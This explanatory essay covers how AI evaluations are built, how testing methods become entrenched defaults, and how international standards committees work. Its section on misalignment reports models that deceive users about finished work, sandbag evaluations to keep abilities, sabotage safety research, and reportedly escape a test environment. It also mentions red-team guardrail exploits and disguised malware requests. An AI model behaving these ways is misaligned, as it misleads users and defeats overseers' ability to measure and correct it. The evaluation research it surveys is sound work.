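# Whose AI Evaluation Methods Become the Default, and Why It Matters for Alignment

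## The parts of an evaluation method, and what it means to test for misalignment

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and what harm could follow. Developers test models before release, governments test them for threats to national security, and companies test whether a system they want to buy works for them. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities that followed an international meeting of more than 100 participants, risk assessments now determine whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

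An evaluation method is the whole procedure behind such a result: the list of risks, the tests, the rules for running and scoring them, and the threshold for acting on the outcome. The test questions are only one part of the method, though newcomers often mistake them for all of it. Two teams can put identical questions to the same model and still disagree about whether it is safe to release, because they made different choices in other parts of the procedure.

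### From a list of risks to a decision

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new language model would help criminals break into computer networks. It starts with a risk taxonomy, a list of risk categories that determines what testers look for. The list might include cyberattacks, biological weapons and voter manipulation. The important choice is what to leave out, because no later step adds a missing category, and a model can pass every test while still posing the missing risk.

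A category of harm such as "cyberattack" is too broad to test. It covers both a teenager who reuses a known trick against a school and a state agency that uses hundreds of AI agents to attack a power grid, and a test designed for the first case reveals little about the second. The government therefore needs a threat model, which is a specific account of who causes the harm, how, and what the AI contributes.

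The threat model points to a quantity to measure. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) offer a template for stating it: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". Here that could be the share (amount) of successful break-ins (concept) among attempts (instances) on simulated company networks (population). Each of the four slots is open to dispute, and researchers often leave them vague. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that people in machine learning appear to jump from a loose idea to a measuring instrument. For example, someone might write a hundred questions about "hacking skill" without deciding whether the phrase means discovering new flaws in software, exploiting known ones,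 or moving through a network unnoticed.

That shortcut threatens construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common ways a test can lack it. The test may cover only part of the skill, or something irrelevant, such as fluent and wordy answers, may raise the score.

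The next part is the test items, which are the individual questions or tasks. A common format in cyber testing is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Whoever writes the items chooses their subject and difficulty, and whether to publish them. Publishing them lets others check the work, but a model that was trained on the items may score higher than it would on unseen ones. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests reducing this risk by keeping questions or answers private.

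The running conditions are how the model is run on the test items, including the wording of the prompt, the tools and computation available to the model, the number of attempts it gets, and whether the developer's safety filters are on. Newspaper reports of AI test results rarely mention these conditions, though they can change the results a great deal, as the cyber example at the end of this section shows.

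Scoring turns the model's output into a number. A short program can score a capture-the-flag task by checking whether the flag is right. No such program exists for an essay on laboratory technique, so testers use human experts or, more cheaply, another language model as the grader. Testers also decide how to combine results. An average over all attempts describes typical performance, but the single worst outcome may matter more to someone worried about catastrophe.

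The last two parts are the threshold, which is the score at which someone has to act, and the decision, which might be to release the model, delay it, restrict access or add protections. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about acceptable risk. If a test shows that a model succeeds at breaking into hospital networks 10% of the time under certain conditions, someone still has to decide whether 10% is too much. For some risks, nobody knows where to set the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is difficult to determine how likely models would have to be to undermine human control before mandatory countermeasures were justified. It adds that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, so even with an agreed threshold it would be hard to tell when a model had crossed it.

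### Kinds of test

Six terms come up constantly in this field.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields, is one.
- Red teaming is testing in which people or programs actively search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. In one large competition, Singapore AISI reports, the search turned up more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in public use.
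- A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model hold. A tester might ask for working malware, count the refusals, and then repeat the request in disguise.
- A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. An example is a trial that gives half of a group of laboratory novices access to AI models and leaves the other half with the ordinary internet.
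- A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had seven models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.
- A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *PropensityBench* (2025) simulates situations in which a model has dangerous tools within reach and is under pressure to finish a task, to see whether it would use them.

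The terms overlap, since a benchmark can measure a capability or a propensity, and much safeguard testing is red teaming. But one kind of result can't substitute for another. Red teaming deliberately searches for failures, so it doesn't show how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a search assistant that sometimes produces stereotypes, where a developer who used red-team conversations to estimate the rate in everyday use would vastly overestimate it.

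Two studies of biology novices show how much results can depend on the choice of test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems at a computer from about 5% to over 17%.

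Both results can be right, because answering questions about virology and keeping cells alive in a dish are different skills. The computer test therefore doesn't measure who could produce a virus. So few people finished the laboratory trial that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A pooled analysis estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than today's.

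### What misalignment looks like

Misalignment means that a system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Testers mostly work with behaviour they can observe, though the word can sound like a claim about a machine's inner life. Much of what they look for falls into four kinds of behaviour.

The most ordinary misaligned behaviour is deceiving a user. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a chatbot that is asked to improve some code and reports that it has done so when it has not. Training against such behaviour cut the rate of deception from 31.4% to 14.2% on a set of conversations representative of real use, some with prompts that might lead a model to deceive.

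A model sabotages a task when it appears to cooperate but does the work badly on purpose. For instance, an AI research assistant might slip flawed examples into the data its users need for a safety experiment.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is a problem for evaluation itself. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described one case in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The researchers let models discover, from material in their test environment, that if they scored high in mathematics, their mathematical ability would be removed. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to keep the ability, so they would do badly on purpose.

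A model exceeds its permissions when it uses access that nobody granted it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports from 2026 that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Even a well-made capability test cannot establish any of these tendencies, because the tester asks the model to do its best. If a tester tells a model to write a convincing lie and it complies, the tester learns that the model can lie and that it follows instructions. The tester still doesn't know whether the model would lie to a customer, unasked, to cover up a failed task. To find out, the tester has to build situations where the model can either be honest or deceive, and let it choose. The result is the rate at which the model deceives across many such situations, and it depends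 on which situations the tester thought of.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the difference between capabilities and propensities mathematically. The standard model of a capability gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always improves the chance of success, but a propensity such as caution can hurt performance when there is too little or too much of it. For example, a reckless investor may lose money, while an overly cautious one may never invest. The paper therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)), where θ is the strength of the propensity and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely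 only when θ lies between the lower limit L and the upper limit U. In the paper's experiments, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

*PropensityBench* found that general capability was largely unrelated to how safely models behaved under pressure, so a capability score is unlikely to show how a model tends to behave. Sandbagging also makes the score harder to interpret, since a low score can come from a model that lacks a skill or from one that is hiding it. Capability tests are still useful here, because a model that can't sabotage a project without getting caught is less dangerous whatever its tendencies, but they offer less reassurance as models improve.

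*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a propensity evaluation based on a threat model in which an AI research assistant inside a leading AI company sabotages safety research. The team built simulated assignments, such as generating training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and gave the assistant chances to do the work badly. In some versions, they told the assistant that it was the model being modified. They also varied the purpose of the research and whether a human user was present. A language model graded the transcripts, and people reviewed a sample of those it flagged as sabotage.

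The team found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, although two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often openly refused to take part. The result is evidence about how the models behave on those assignments, but weaker evidence about how they behave in general because, as the researchers point out, a model might sabotage only when it is very confident of escaping notice, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Similar testing has since continued on newer systems. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

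### One model, two cyber scores

Running conditions matter even for a plain capability test. Suppose a tester gives a model a set of capture-the-flag tasks. In a bare test, the tester pastes each task into a basic prompt, provides no tools and accepts one answer. In an equipped test, the same model gets a command line and a programming language, and it can keep submitting flags, with feedback each time on whether it has succeeded. It can also use up to 50 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) per run. The tester runs every task five times. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar equipped test for AISI's suite of 71 cyber tasks.

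Elicitation is the extra effort of adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out a capability that the model has. Giving a model a command line raises its score because without one it can describe a break-in but cannot probe the target, read the error message and try something else. A larger token budget also helps, because long tasks use many tokens and a tight budget cuts off the hardest ones first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours and that no model completed on a budget below 30 million tokens.

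Allowing more attempts can greatly raise a model's measured success rate without any change in the model. If a model solves a task one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The 65% figure may be the relevant one for an attacker, who often loses little from a failed break-in and can easily tell when one succeeds. The 10% figure better reflects how dependable the model would be as a company's security assistant.

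AISI has measured how much the token budget alone can change a result. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated that one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. The gain varies by subject, so no fixed multiplier would correct for it. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

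Each score can be correct, because the two tests measure different things. A restricted test shows what a user with little money or skill might get out of the model. If the restrictions stay the same from year to year, it also shows how models are changing. AISI holds one of its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens for this reason, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The equipped test shows how far a determined and well-funded attacker could get.

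The case for judging danger by the restricted figure is weaker than it looks, though. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, which most criminals can afford. The same article gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If a regulator required extra safeguards at 20%, that model would be subject to them only if it were tested with the larger budget.

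Somebody has to set that budget, draw up the risk list, write the threat model and set the threshold. Few of the companies, regulators and customers who rely on test results will do all of this themselves. Most will use an existing procedure, and so rely on choices that other people made.

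## How a method becomes the default and why it may persist

A default evaluation method is the one people use unless they have both a reason and the means to choose another. For example, a hospital buying an AI system may distrust the usual test, but if nobody on its staff can design a better one, it will probably rely on the usual test anyway. One rough sign that a method is the default is that companies seldom have to justify using it to a regulator or a customer, but usually have to justify using anything else.

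Several things resemble a default without being one:

- A legal requirement binds people, but it may not tell them which method to use. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul all call for risk assessments while largely leaving the method undefined. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" methods, and experts don't agree on what those are.
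- A formal standard is a document that a recognised body has adopted by a set procedure. Following it is voluntary unless a law takes it up, as the political scientists Büthe and Mattli explain in *Standards for global markets* (2010). It can also sit unread.
- A best-practice document is advice. The Network's suggestion that testers keep some questions private has effect only where testers follow it.
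- A popular benchmark may have many users who take no decision on the result, and it leaves the threat model and the threshold for somebody else to settle.

Any of these can turn into a default. A method can also become one with no official backing at all.

### Routes to default status

A law can create a default by naming a method, though legislators more often refer to a document written by others. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so a company that prefers another method has the extra work of proving that it complies. Büthe and Mattli also describe a World Trade Organization agreement that requires members to base rules affecting market access on international standards whenever possible. A voluntary standard can therefore become part of the law in countries that took no part in writing it.

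Large buyers, including government agencies, may sign procurement contracts only for products that comply with a particular standard. A seller with one such customer has to run the test anyway and can easily show the same result to everyone else.

Agreement among experts gives a method authority that a single company's procedure lacks. The agreement need not be unanimous. ISO and the IEC, the two largest international standards bodies, define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition. They expect opponents to give technical reasons, so a committee can overrule a member who objects to a draft without giving any.

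Ready-made software makes one method much easier to use than the others. A tester who can run an existing test in an afternoon with Inspect, a free framework from AISI, needs a strong reason to spend a month building a different one. The software also comes with settings already chosen, so a tester may use somebody else's prompt or number of attempts without noticing there was a choice.

Methods also spread by imitation. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and abusive output, relies on the Perspective API, an automatic scoring service that is now due to close. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), the two became the accepted standard for measuring toxicity, and larger test suites incorporated them despite their known biases and conceptual flaws. Each researcher had a sensible reason to use the scoring service, since it allowed comparison with earlier papers,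 and this helps explain how a flawed instrument can spread through a field.

### QWERTY and the idea of lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a default persists because switching is expensive or difficult, even when a better method exists. The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, whose history David (1985) told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built an early typewriter whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He spent years rearranging its alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams, and the gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. QWERTY's position was still weak at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines that used it. Rival typewriters without the metal arms soon reached the market. Some had a keyboard called the "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters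 that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers taught on Remington's keyboard from the start. Three conditions then worked together. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter was useful to an office only if it could hire people who knew the keyboard. The second was economies of scale, since each QWERTY machine an office bought made QWERTY a better skill to learn, and each trained typist made the machine a better purchase. The third was that the investment was hard to reverse. Manufacturers could change their keyboards more cheaply than typists could retrain, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

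David adds that expectations can widen a small lead. If buyers think a system will win, they choose it for that reason, which helps it win. If a government announced that it intended to adopt a method, the announcement could have the same effect on AI testers, even before anyone had used the method.

All three of David's conditions have plausible counterparts in AI evaluation. Test items have to fit the software that runs them and the skills of the staff who interpret the results. Readers learn more from a score when other developers have published scores on the same test. A new test interrupts the record of past results, which is why AISI keeps one of its cyber tests at an old token budget.

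### Arthur's model in numbers

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this kind of story mathematically, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He begins with an island where cars arrive before there is a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Drivers choose at random until one side happens to get ahead, and then everyone joins it. An observer who knew every driver's preferences still could not have predicted which side would win.

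Now suppose that two evaluation methods, A and B, compete for a large number of evaluators, who choose one after another in random order. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. To an evaluator who prefers B, method A is worth a + s·n<sub>A</sub> and method B is worth b + s·n<sub>B</sub>. Here a and b are the values of the two methods before anyone has adopted them, n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the value that each earlier adopter adds. This evaluator will choose A, against their own preference, when

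n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub> > (b − a) / s.

Suppose evaluators value their preferred method 3 units more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a method adds 0.5 units to its value. Once A leads by more than 6 adopters (3 / 0.5), even evaluators who prefer B choose A. The table shows one possible history for evaluators who prefer B, who initially value A at 7 and B at 10.

| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
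|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | B |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 | B |
| 16 | 10 | 15 | 15 | Tie |
| 17 | 10 | 15.5 | 15 | A |
| 40 | 10 | 27 | 15 | A |

While the lead is small, everyone follows their own preference, and each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Eventually one method gets 7 ahead, and from then on everybody chooses it. With these numbers, that takes 49 adopters on average. If each earlier adopter added 1 unit instead of 0.5, a lead of 4 would be enough and the average would fall to 16, so the more people gain from using the same method, the sooner one method takes over.

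Early luck has a large effect on which method wins. With no head start, each method has an even chance. If three pilot projects happen to use A before the other evaluators choose, A's chance of winning rises to 10 in 14, or 71%, although nobody's opinion of either method has changed.

The model also shows why it is hard to intervene late. When 17 evaluators have chosen A and 10 have chosen B, a subsidy of just over half a unit would bring evaluators who prefer B back to it. At 40 to 10, that would take more than 12 units. A subsidy above 18 units would also attract evaluators who prefer A, and B would take over instead. Arthur concludes that a government trying to keep both options in use has little room for error, since too small a subsidy has no effect and too large a subsidy drives out the leader.

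Neither method is better for everyone in this example. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the literature, reproduces different numbers that Arthur used to show that an inferior method can win. Here all adopters have the same tastes. Method A is worth 10 units to the first adopter and gains 1 unit with every ten adoptions, while method B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everyone chooses A, because it is always worth more than the 4 units the first adopter of B would get. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 units, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

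These results depend on a method continuing to become more useful as more people adopt it. If that benefit levels off, two methods can share the market. Arthur's model also predicts sharing when technologies get worse with adoption, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have dammed the best rivers.

### The dispute over inferior defaults

David thought typists had settled on the wrong keyboard. He pointed to an alternative that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932, and to US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which the gains from retraining typists covered the cost within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined the same history and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. Puffert accepts that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer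 give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6%, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Even a 10% advantage may not justify the cost of retraining.

Later work also weakens the idea that QWERTY was an accident. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would make neighbouring metal arms strike one after the other. This would happen about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 14 with an alphabetical keyboard, and once every 27 with Dvorak's. QWERTY was therefore an excellent solution to a problem that typewriters later stopped having. Part of David's case still holds, since the layout outlived its original purpose. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's main mechanism, which was that typing lessons were available for only one keyboard.

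Their broader objection is that a choice can persist without a market having failed. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three situations that people tend to describe with the same words. An early choice may persist and do no harm, like which side someone parts their hair on. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Or people may stay with a worse option even though they know of a better one and could feasibly switch to it. Only the third shows a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because anyone who knows of the better option can profit by promoting it. In Arthur's second example, the owner of method B could pay the first adopters to choose it and recover the money later.

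Their main illustration is the contest between the Betamax and VHS video recorder formats. Sony put Betamax on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its compact cassettes recorded for only an hour at first. VHS used a larger cassette, and the machines that RCA launched in 1977 recorded for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, so a long head start did not save a product that lacked what customers wanted. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports similar evidence from the laboratory, where the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets to see whether people would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases of it.

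Puffert's best example on the other side is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. Research by the historian Peter Scott suggests that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But regulations that had once made sense helped keep the old wagons in use by protecting the collieries and other businesses that owned many of them, and a railway gained little from new wagons until most of the old ones were gone. The old wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries.

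AI evaluation resembles the coal wagons more than the video recorders. A company that owns a format can cut its price to win customers, but free government guidance usually has no owner who would earn money by displacing a worse method. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) confine their negative finding to private markets and say that less is known about other settings, which would include legislatures and standards committees. Their distinction between known and unknown errors is still useful here, because nobody yet knows which tests best predict harm from AI, and a poor default today may be an honest mistake. It becomes the troubling kind of lock-in if evidence for a better method appears and testers still can't switch.

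### Who gets their way in a standards committee

In Arthur's model, chance decides which method gets ahead, but it plays a much smaller role in standards committees. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their book *The New Global Rulers*, describes international standard-setting as a political process conducted in technical language. Success depends more on learning about a proposal early and presenting a united position than on a country's economic power.

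Both advantages follow from the procedure at ISO and the IEC. A committee decides the scope and basic principles of a standard first and the details later, and it can't return to a settled stage unless members reject the draft outright. Someone who arrives late may improve the wording of a test but will struggle to change the list of things to test for. A united position helps because committees try to satisfy each national member. If experts from one country contradict one another, the committee can't tell what would satisfy that country.

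Büthe and Mattli tested this with a survey of firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which received 1,385 responses. Both American and European firms rated involvement, especially early involvement, as by far the most important reason for their successes. American firms reported more often than European ones that the first draft of an international standard differed from their current practice. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how standard-setting is organised domestically. European countries usually have a single national standards body, which passes information to firms and settles on a common position. The United States has several hundred competing bodies, which treat news of an upcoming standard as something to sell to their members. In accounting, where American institutions are better coordinated, American interests tend to prevail.

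The reversal in accounting is good evidence that organisation matters, because a general European advantage could not explain it. But the survey dates from 2001 and 2002, covers manufactured goods, and relies on firms' own accounts of why they succeeded. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* also finds that China has greatly increased its participation and leadership in both bodies over the past few decades. The procedural argument should still apply to AI evaluation, since it depends on the committee's rules and not on the product.

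### Benchmarks come and go quickly

Early benchmarks no longer dominate AI evaluation, so lock-in is not strong everywhere. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was useful for about 14 months. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

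SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, was a leading benchmark of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which analyses 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models from one another. Saturation need not be a failure. If the test was valid, it means that models can now do the task. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how saturation happens. Models master the easy items first, and those items then add nothing to the comparison. Further gains in the score depend on fewer and fewer questions, and eventually researchers need a harder set. General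 language tests went through this cycle from GLUE to SuperGLUE and on to later suites such as MMLU.

Some designers now plan for benchmarks to expire. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and it says that the life cycle of benchmarks has shrunk from years to months. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says that whether lifetimes are getting shorter is still an open question, and that researchers would need an agreed measure of usefulness and dated histories of scores to show it. FrontierMath shows that a hard benchmark can expire quickly, but one case isn't enough to establish a trend.

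Arthur's model helps to explain the turnover. Lock-in requires that adopting one method tends to displace another, but a developer can run a dozen benchmarks on the same model. The benefits of popularity may also run out. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that fixed tests can become less able to distinguish between models once they are central targets of competition, because developers work towards them and the questions leak into training data. Past a certain point, each new user makes a benchmark a little less valuable to the others, as with the hydroelectric dam.

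### What may last longer than the questions

New benchmarks often resemble the ones they replace. MMLU-Pro followed MMLU with harder questions and better control over the order of the answers, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder still. LiveBench makes a larger change by drawing on recent material. All three still give a model a set of questions and produce a score that people can use to rank models.

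This is partly because a new benchmark of a familiar type can use existing software, fits into existing tables of results and needs little explanation. A propensity evaluation like AISI's simulated research assignments needs a different environment and kind of grading, and its results are harder to rank. These are the switching costs David described, and they apply more to changing the type of test than to changing any particular question.

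The toxicity benchmark RealToxicityPrompts suggests that a way of defining a risk can persist too. Researchers kept using it after its flaws had been documented, and so kept using one scoring service's definition of toxicity. It may have lasted because many papers depended on it, or because nobody offered a convenient substitute. Only the first explanation would be lock-in, and Branford and Kraft don't separate the two.

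For risk taxonomies, the case for persistence rests mostly on reasoning. When a benchmark saturates, the scores visibly bunch together at the top, but a gap in a taxonomy doesn't show up in scores because no test covers it. Taxonomies also compete more directly than benchmarks do. A company with a fixed testing budget can add a cheap set of questions, but it can't easily organise its staff and reports around several lists of risks. If a law then refers to one list, changing it requires a new decision by legislators or officials.

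However, there is little sign that everyone has settled on one taxonomy. Jackson and colleagues cite the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks with many overlapping entries, as evidence that AI risks are less standardised than those in other industries. Nobody seems to have compared how long taxonomies and benchmarks last, so the claim that taxonomies last longer is only a reasonable prediction. Researchers could test it using public documents, by recording when each category or test entered use, how long critics had objected to it and when testers dropped it.

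### Benchmarks and power

Somebody chose what each benchmark rewards, whether or not the benchmark lasts. Branford and Kraft argue that this choice gives well-funded companies power over everyone else in the field. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young described several forms of oppression that can arise without anyone intending them, and Branford and Kraft find four of these in benchmarking.

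Exploitation occurs when many researchers work to raise a score and a few large companies turn the resulting improvements into products. Marginalisation affects researchers who lack the computing power to compete and those who work on languages that the leading benchmarks ignore. People are powerless when they take part but have no say over the terms, as when a skilled researcher must report results on a benchmark they consider poor. Young's term "cultural imperialism" applies when people treat one group's idea of a good answer as a neutral standard. In an earlier study, Kraft and others examined 20 question-answering datasets and found that several contained too many questions about men and about Western places.

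Their account of incentives is the most useful part for alignment. Training data cost money, so a developer has little reason to collect material that won't raise its benchmark score. A benchmark with few questions about a region therefore discourages work on that region, even if every developer means well. The same would apply to misalignment. If companies win customers and prestige through tests of coding and mathematics, they have less to gain publicly from showing that their models don't deceive people.

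Branford and Kraft also document conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the model's release, and only a verbal agreement stopped OpenAI from training on the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders who relied on the score didn't know who had paid for the test.

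The conclusion that these harms are an avoidable injustice is harder to accept as it stands. Branford and Kraft call an injustice "avoidable" when powerful actors could change an unjust structure but don't. Yet they also say that benchmarks remain in use partly because there is no better alternative so far. A company can disclose who funded a test, so failing to do so is plainly avoidable, but it is much less clear that any company could replace ranking by benchmark on its own. The paper also goes too far in claiming that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut outsiders out, since the rise in FrontierMath scores recorded a real gain in mathematical ability. Because the paper's argument is conceptual, it can't show how much research would have gone elsewhere under different benchmarks.

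Their remedy is local evaluation, specific to each use and repeated over time, with public forums where the people affected can contest the method. This would make it harder for one flawed test to become universal, but it would also give up some of the benefits of a shared method. If every hospital designed its own test, a patient group could challenge the one at its own hospital, but a regulator would find it hard to tell whether one hospital's system was safer than another's.

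## Formal standards at ISO, IEC and ITU, including red teaming

A regulator who wants every hospital to test AI the same way can turn to a formal standard. Three international bodies write most of the relevant ones. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers subjects from food safety to shipping containers, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with different members and rules from the other two. ISO and the IEC share an information technology committee, JTC 1, which has had a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. SC 42's work includes a series on how to test AI systems.

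SC 42 has grown since its early years. An archived ISO page lists 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards as of December 2020. SmartCitiesWorld reported more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts when the committee met in Singapore in April 2026.

### From proposal to publication

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Companies have no vote, but their employees take part as experts nominated by a national body. Each country settles its position in a "mirror committee" that follows SC 42's work.

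A project begins with a proposal that sets out the scope, the reasons for the work and usually a draft outline. Members then vote on whether to start. In October 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) requested a twelve-week ballot on a standard for describing machine-learning models and supported a Chinese expert, Wanzhong Ma, as project editor. An editor assembles the drafts and proposes answers to comments, and so has some influence over the text.

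If the vote succeeds, a working group starts writing. According to India's standards body, BIS, individual experts develop the working drafts, and every member country can comment through its mirror committee from the committee draft onwards. The structure and topics are usually in place by then.

The remaining votes depend on the type of document. An International Standard needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and then must pass a second vote on the final draft under the same rule, according to ISO (2026). A technical specification needs only a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote. Committees choose this form when a subject is still developing or when members aren't ready to agree on a full standard, and they review the document within three years. A technical specification can still contain requirements, so a customer can write it into a contract.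 So far, SC 42's testing series consists of technical specifications.

The process is slow compared with the pace of AI development. *Opening Plenary Report* (Filip, 2024) lists two SC 42 projects whose schedules were extended to 36 months, one from 24 months and the other from 18. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath Tier 4 can saturate sooner than that, so a standard that named particular test questions could be out of date before publication. A committee can avoid this by standardising only the procedure, but then every tester has more choices to make.

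### Who can afford to take part

ISO and the IEC don't pay the experts, so an employer or a government has to cover their time and travel. SC 42 holds two plenary meetings a year, recently in places as far apart as Versailles and Singapore, so a 36-month project spans about six. A large software company can assign somebody to this for three years more easily than a university laboratory with a good new test for deception, whose researchers would probably get more credit for publishing a paper.

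Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards represent people who can't attend SC 42 meetings. ISO lists them among the committee's liaison organisations, which can see documents and contribute but can't vote. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has the same status. None of the liaison organisations specialises in testing for misalignment, though people who do can join through a national body.

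Commenting on a proposed standard costs less than attending meetings. BSI published the full proposal for a standard on testing generative AI and invited comments on its website. But reading the finished documents costs money. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the first published part of the testing series, and a company that wants to apply it also needs the older software-testing standards it builds on. The price is trivial for a bank, but it may stop a small charity from checking what its supplier's claim of compliance means.

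### Why trade law gives standards extra weight

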